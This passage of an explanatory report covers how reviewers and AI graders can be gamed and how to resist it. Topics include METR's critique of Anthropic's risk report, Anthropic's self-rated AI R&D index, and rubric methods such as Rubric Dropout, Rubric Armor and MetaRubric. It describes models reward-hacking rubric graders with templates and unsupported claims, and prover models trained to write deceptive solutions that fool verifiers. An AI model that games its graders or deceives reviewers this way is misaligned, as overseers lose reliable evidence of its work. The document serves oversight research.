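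A later review by METR (2026) was more critical. It judged that the evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research considerably, well before it automated the work completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, also includes the objections about the survey and partial automation.

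It is unclear whether Claude drafted any part of these reports, and METR's criticism is about weak reasoning rather than gaming. Comparing the individual survey answers with independent records of what the respondents got done would show how much the survey misled Anthropic.

A model could draft a safety case for a factory or a licence application for a nuclear reactor in the same way. The regulator would have to check whether the calculations and test reports cited in the application exist and support its claims, a check that Deloitte's client missed. The regulator would also have to inspect the plant to see whether it matches the description, as with the workshop's fan. A model that had read many successful applications could imitate their structure and vocabulary without any information about this particular plant, so a polished draft would be even weaker evidence of careful engineering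 than one written by engineers.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, so Claude was helping to assess its own work.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

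The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and small mistakes there could change the headline figure a good deal. Suppose exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the rating model wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4. If the true share at AL4 was $x$, then

$$x+0.1\,(0.9-x)=0.26$$

which gives an $x$ of about 19%. But the same mistake could not explain the rise since February. A rating model that made it then would have reported at least 1% at AL4 unless less than a tenth of the work was at AL3. So the increase is probably real, unless the ratings became more generous or the records themselves changed. The second possibility deserves a check, because about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they wrote more of the records, the rating model would have been relying more on Claude's own descriptions of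 its work.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two of Anthropic's caveats, that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. One such risk appeared in GDPval, whose automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers.

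METR has since studied the speed of Anthropic's research from inside the company, between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

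This assessment supports the view that AI is speeding up the work, but it does not verify the 26% figure, because a company could move twice as fast whether AI led a tenth of its tasks or half of them. Outsiders also can't examine the evidence properly, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping other companies speed up.

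There is no sign that Anthropic or its models gamed the index, and it is unclear which way they would want to push it. A high figure might impress investors before the company's planned IPO, while a low one might reassure people who worry that AI development is getting out of control. The best check would be for outside raters to read the full logs for a random sample of tasks and rate them again without seeing the model's ratings. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, which could make this check possible.

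Other measures would depend less on anyone's rating. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. An auditor could compare that figure with the company's accounts. The figure would not show how much of the research Claude had led, but describing Claude's work more persuasively would not change it.

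## Tests of scoring and review methods that resist gaming

When an organisation changes how it scores or reviews documents, it needs to know whether bad ones still get through. It can test this by mixing documents with known flaws in with the ordinary ones, without warning the reviewers, and counting how many of the flawed ones they approve. The overall approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved documents are bad.

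### Planting known flaws

Suppose 20% of documents are flawed, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 documents, they approve 760 sound ones and 60 flawed ones, so overall approval is 82%, and 7.3% of the approved documents are flawed. Then the writers start using a model trained on reviewer approval, and reviewers approve 48% of the flawed documents, an increase much like the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Reviewers now approve 96 flawed documents. Overall approval rises to 85.6%, and 11.2% of the approved documents are flawed.

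A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether the documents improved or reviewers became less alert. Approval would also have reached 85.6% if reviewers had stayed as alert as before and the share of flawed documents had fallen to about 14.5%. Only 5.1% of approved documents would then be flawed. Planting flaws lets the manager distinguish the two explanations, because the manager knows which documents reviewers should reject.

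The test requires a fair number of planted documents. With 50 before the change and 50 after, a standard significance test would detect a rise from 30% to 48% only about 45% of the time. With 100 before and 100 after, it would detect that rise about 75% of the time. The manager should also plant some documents known to be sound, since reviewers could catch every flaw by rejecting every document.

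Planted flaws also need to resemble the ones authors and models produce on their own, because a method can catch deliberate flaws and miss natural ones, as Wen and colleagues' detector did. Flaws that leave no trace in the text, such as the missing sentence about the fan, still need a check on the booth itself, like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The same method works on AI graders. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) used 1,000 answers that a grader had credited with meeting some criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only the generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did. GPT-5.5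 may have missed some of the relevant content, but small slips could hardly explain rates this high.

### When a score can reward real work

Planted flaws measure how often reviewers fail, but to change what authors do, an organisation has to change the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, an author divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The reviewer sees only features of the result, not the activities, and turns those features into a score that never falls when a feature improves.

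Suppose head office scores two features of the workshop's assessment, the account of the hazard ($F_1$) and the account of the control ($F_2$). The safety officer can spend $x_1$ hours polishing the first account, $x_3$ hours polishing the second, or $x_2$ hours working on the booth, which gives the officer something true to write in both:

$$F_1=x_1+\alpha x_2,\qquad F_2=\alpha x_2+x_3$$

If the score is $\beta_1F_1+\beta_2F_2$, an hour of polishing earns $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$, and an hour on the booth earns $\alpha(\beta_1+\beta_2)$.

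| $\alpha$ | Weights | An hour on the booth earns | The best hour of polishing earns | The officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | works on the booth |
| 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | polishes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | polishes |

When $\alpha$ is 0.6, head office gets real work as long as neither weight exceeds 0.6. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, no choice of weights gets real work, because an hour on the booth adds 0.4 to each feature, while an hour split evenly between the two kinds of polishing adds 0.5 to each. The officer can raise both features by moving time from the booth to polishing, so any score that rewards better features will reward the switch.

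Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of conversion is the only obstacle. If authors can't convert the desired effort into something else that improves their features, some weighted sum of those features will induce that effort, and a fast algorithm can find the weights. If no weighted sum works, no more complicated formula that rewards better features will work either.

Scoring an additional feature can make real work earn more than polishing. If head office also scored a log of airflow readings, and work on the booth improved that score at the same rate, an hour of work would earn 0.4 under equal weights and an hour of polishing only 0.33. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar example about restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings in more reviews and more visits. Reviewers should therefore look for criteria that real work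 improves together but that authors would have to fake separately.

This advice helps less when a language model writes the document, because the model can't repair the fan and can invent an airflow reading as easily as it can copy a real one. The log would improve the incentives only if somebody checked it against the meter.

The model also assumes that authors know the scoring rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies authors who may not fully understand the rule or how their work affects their score, and who want to pass rather than score as high as possible. This is closer to most document review, where a safety case gains little from scoring far above the passing threshold.

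### Keeping authors unsure of the criteria

Reviewers can also deliberately create uncertainty about the scoring rule by publishing every criterion but leaving authors unsure which ones will count most. Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of keeping the criteria themselves secret, because people can infer them from past decisions and because secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works.

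Using unpredictable assessments to discourage gaming is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. Bevan and Hood used the same comparison in 2004 when they proposed more randomness in how the National Health Service assessed hospitals. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when unpredictability is beneficial.

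Ederer and colleagues built on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with two tasks that the principal wants done in balance. One task is easier for the agent, but only the agent knows which. Under any published set of linear pay rules, even if agents can choose among them, at least one type of agent will neglect a task. The principal therefore announces two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and tosses a coin to choose between them after the agent has done the work.

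A simplified version shows why this can help. Suppose an author has one unit of effort to divide between criteria A and B, and each point on B takes 20% more effort than a point on A. If the author knows that both criteria will count equally, they put everything into A and score 1 on A and 0 on B. If a coin toss decides which one counts, an author who dislikes risk won't put everything into A. For example, an author whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the score would divide the effort equally, scoring 0.5 on A and 0.42 on B. An author who cares only about the average score would still put everything into A.

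The coin toss makes the agent's pay riskier, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that the hidden scheme is worse than some open one if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the principal has little need for balance between the tasks. The hidden scheme wins when, for example, the agent has only a slight preference between the tasks. These comparisons all use linear pay rules. A complicated enough open rule could match the hidden scheme at lower cost, but it would be hard to describe and hard for the agent to understand. The article contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how real authors would respond.

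One objection to secrecy is that authors need to know what is expected of them. A safety officer who has never heard that head office cares about solvent vapour may not measure it. Authors can also reasonably complain if identical documents get different marks.

The first complaint doesn't apply if the reviewer publishes the full list and randomises only the emphasis, as a teacher publishes the syllabus but not the exam questions. Drawing a new emphasis for each document also leaves no secret to leak. The complaint about unequal marks is harder to answer. One solution is to randomise how closely reviewers check each item but judge every item by the same standard, so that chance affects only whose faults are found.

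### Dropping criteria at random during training

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, tested removing rubric criteria at random during AI training. At each training step, the researchers removed 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable.

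Dropping criteria at random can't work in the way Ederer and colleagues describe, because training maximises average reward and doesn't avoid risk. On average, random removal only rescales a draft's lead over its rivals, but it makes some leads less steady than others. Suppose two drafts each lead by 3 points, one because of a single criterion with weight 3 and the other because of three criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first draft loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in eight. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

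They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical or science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from a different source and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They tracked the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two graders, the share of criteria that only the weaker grader credited, and the reward on the training questions. The table gives the stronger grader's average score, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600).

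| Model size (parameters) | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that only the weaker grader credited, in every combination of model size and subject. It hardly changed the reward on the training questions. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gained most on criteria that asked for comparisons or limitations, which are hard to satisfy with a template. It gained nothing on citation criteria, of which the stronger grader accepted at most 0.5% with or without dropout.

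The medical gains are less certain than the table suggests because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The largest medical gain in the table came from training the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The second run scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains are larger, but nobody has repeated them.

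Dropout mostly slowed the decline that follows the best point in training. On science questions, the largest model peaked at 67.5 and then fell 21.5 points without dropout, and peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end. But finding the peak is difficult because it takes the stronger grader, which costs about 20 times as much as the weaker one. Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign needs no second grader, so it might be a cheaper way to find the peak.

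With 60% dropout, the largest medical model did slightly worse than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A rival method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the drafts, did even worse.

Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried removing similar criteria as a group. This raised the stronger grader's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, removing criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

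### Repairing the rubric

Dropout leaves the wording of the criteria alone, so it can't supply one that is missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing and vague criteria before training starts, by planting flaws for the rubric to catch:

1. A model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion and still be bad.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate AI judge checks that the flaw is real and serious.
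3. Another model rewrites the rubric to penalise the flaw.
4. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewing model checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks for that error. This addresses a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, which lacked penalties for faults.

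Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from nine sets, where the benchmark's makers had labelled one answer as better. The repaired rubrics favoured that answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers. The improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists, since the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one set of tests.

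They also trained three small models with rubrics from each method. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all the ones that corrected for length or style. But GPT-4.1 judged all of these results, and during the repairs an AI judge also decided which flaws were real.

MetaRubric changes the grading as well as the rubric. For each criterion, the grader gives the answer three scores from 0 to 1: whether it satisfies the criterion, whether it includes the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. A draft with the claim "ventilation keeps vapour low" might get 0.9 for satisfying the criterion on controls and 0.8 for content, but only 0.1 for support, so it would earn 0.1.

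Between training stages, Fan and Yoon's system also rewords vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing. It adopts a rewording only if the new version preserves the original requirement and brings the grader's verdicts closer to a reference panel's. Part of the reward comes from a small separate model that tries to answer factual questions using the answer, and an answer full of generic reassurance would contain few facts for it to use.

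One of the four tests, PubMedQA, has expert-labelled answers of yes, no or maybe, so it measures correctness instead of another grader's opinion. MetaRubric raised accuracy on this test by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three models, compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric. It beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

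The PubMedQA rubrics also contained the correct answer for each training question, and the grader could check the reasoning against the abstract of a medical paper. A developer who trains a model to write safety cases would rarely have a known correct answer or a source text to check the reasoning against.

Updating the rubric's wording and weights mattered more than the check for evidence. Freezing the wording and weights lowered the score on a set of hard medical conversations by 3.2 points, while removing the check lowered it by 1.2. A model newly trained with the final repaired rubric scored only 9.0 on those conversations, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 8.8 for the untrained model. This suggests that the repairs suited the mistakes the model was making at the time, and that developers would have to keep repairing the rubric.

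### Helping people review

Better rubrics change which documents reach a reviewer, while critiques, debates and clearer explanations are meant to help the reviewer judge those documents. Most of the well-known human studies were done before 2025, with models that are now several generations old.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, using subtle bugs that they had paid people to insert and describe. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

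In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help.

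*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people already had strong opinions. Participants judged the claims after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, and it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

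These studies measured how often people reached the right answer, which is closer to the target than another grader's score. But in the reading studies, both debaters could see the text and quote it against each other. Two models that had read only the officer's second draft could argue at length without mentioning the fan. Debate would be more useful for a safety case if the critic had the maintenance records.

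Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model wrote solutions, and a smaller one learned to judge them. In some rounds the large model had to give a correct solution, and in others a wrong one that would fool the small model. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions meant to be correct but worse at judging those meant to deceive. The method therefore helps reviewers only if the developer can ensure that the model writes the documents in its honest role.

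### Automated review of safety cases

Language models can also review safety cases themselves, which is tempting because a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. One was for a pain-relief pump, and another was for software that predicts how traffic around a self-driving car will move.

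The models reviewed how easy each argument was to follow, whether it obeyed the rules of its notation, whether it said enough to be understood, and whether its reasoning could be attacked. One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Given step-by-step instructions and an example, it averaged 1.57 for its reviews of notation and between 2.02 and 2.12 for the other three criteria. The gap was wider for usefulness alone, at 1.9 for notation and 3.0 for attacks on the reasoning.

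The pump's safety case included a claim that its designers had dealt with the risk of overdose, but no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing evidence and suggested adding test results. Gemini flagged it too, but also flagged a second claim that did have evidence, apparently because the two claims shared a label. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims. They also flagged references to outside documents that the researchers had not given them.

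A check of this kind might have caught the Nimrod's open hazards. It would be much less useful against a gamed document, which is usually strongest in its form. The study also gives no false-approval rate, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case and asked the models for marks, not a decision to approve or reject. Newer models may do better, and planting flaws in the same four cases would be a simple way to test this.

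### Comparing the methods

The methods that take the least effort mostly have the weakest evidence. Dropping criteria takes one changed line of code, while a debate needs a second adviser and more of the reviewer's time.

| Method | Main cost | Failure it addresses | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Writing realistic flawed documents | Nobody knows how many bad documents pass | The reviewers' own error rate |
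| Better-chosen weights | Learning which work improves which criteria | Polishing pays better than real work | Nothing yet; the result is a theorem |
| Random emphasis for human authors | Extra risk for authors | Authors neglect the harder criteria | Nothing yet; the result is a theorem |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Tricks that satisfy the same criterion every time | A stronger AI grader's score |
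| Rubric Armor | Many model calls for each rubric | Missing or vague criteria | Labelled pairs of answers and an AI judge's verdicts |
| MetaRubric | Extra grading and repeated revision | Credit for content that is absent | Correct answers in one test, AI judges' scores in the others |
| Critiques | A trained critic and time to check its claims | Errors that reviewers overlook | Bugs found and people's preferences |
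| Debate | A second adviser and more of the judge's time | One-sided arguments | People's accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Checkable explanations | Extra training | Reasoning that is hard to follow | People's accuracy on mathematics problems |
| Automated review of safety cases | People to correct the reviews | Faults of form | One researcher's ratings |

These methods deal with different failures, so they can be combined. A developer could repair a rubric before training, drop criteria at random during training, and then give human reviewers a critic. Planting flaws in test documents would show whether the combination lets through fewer bad documents than any single method.
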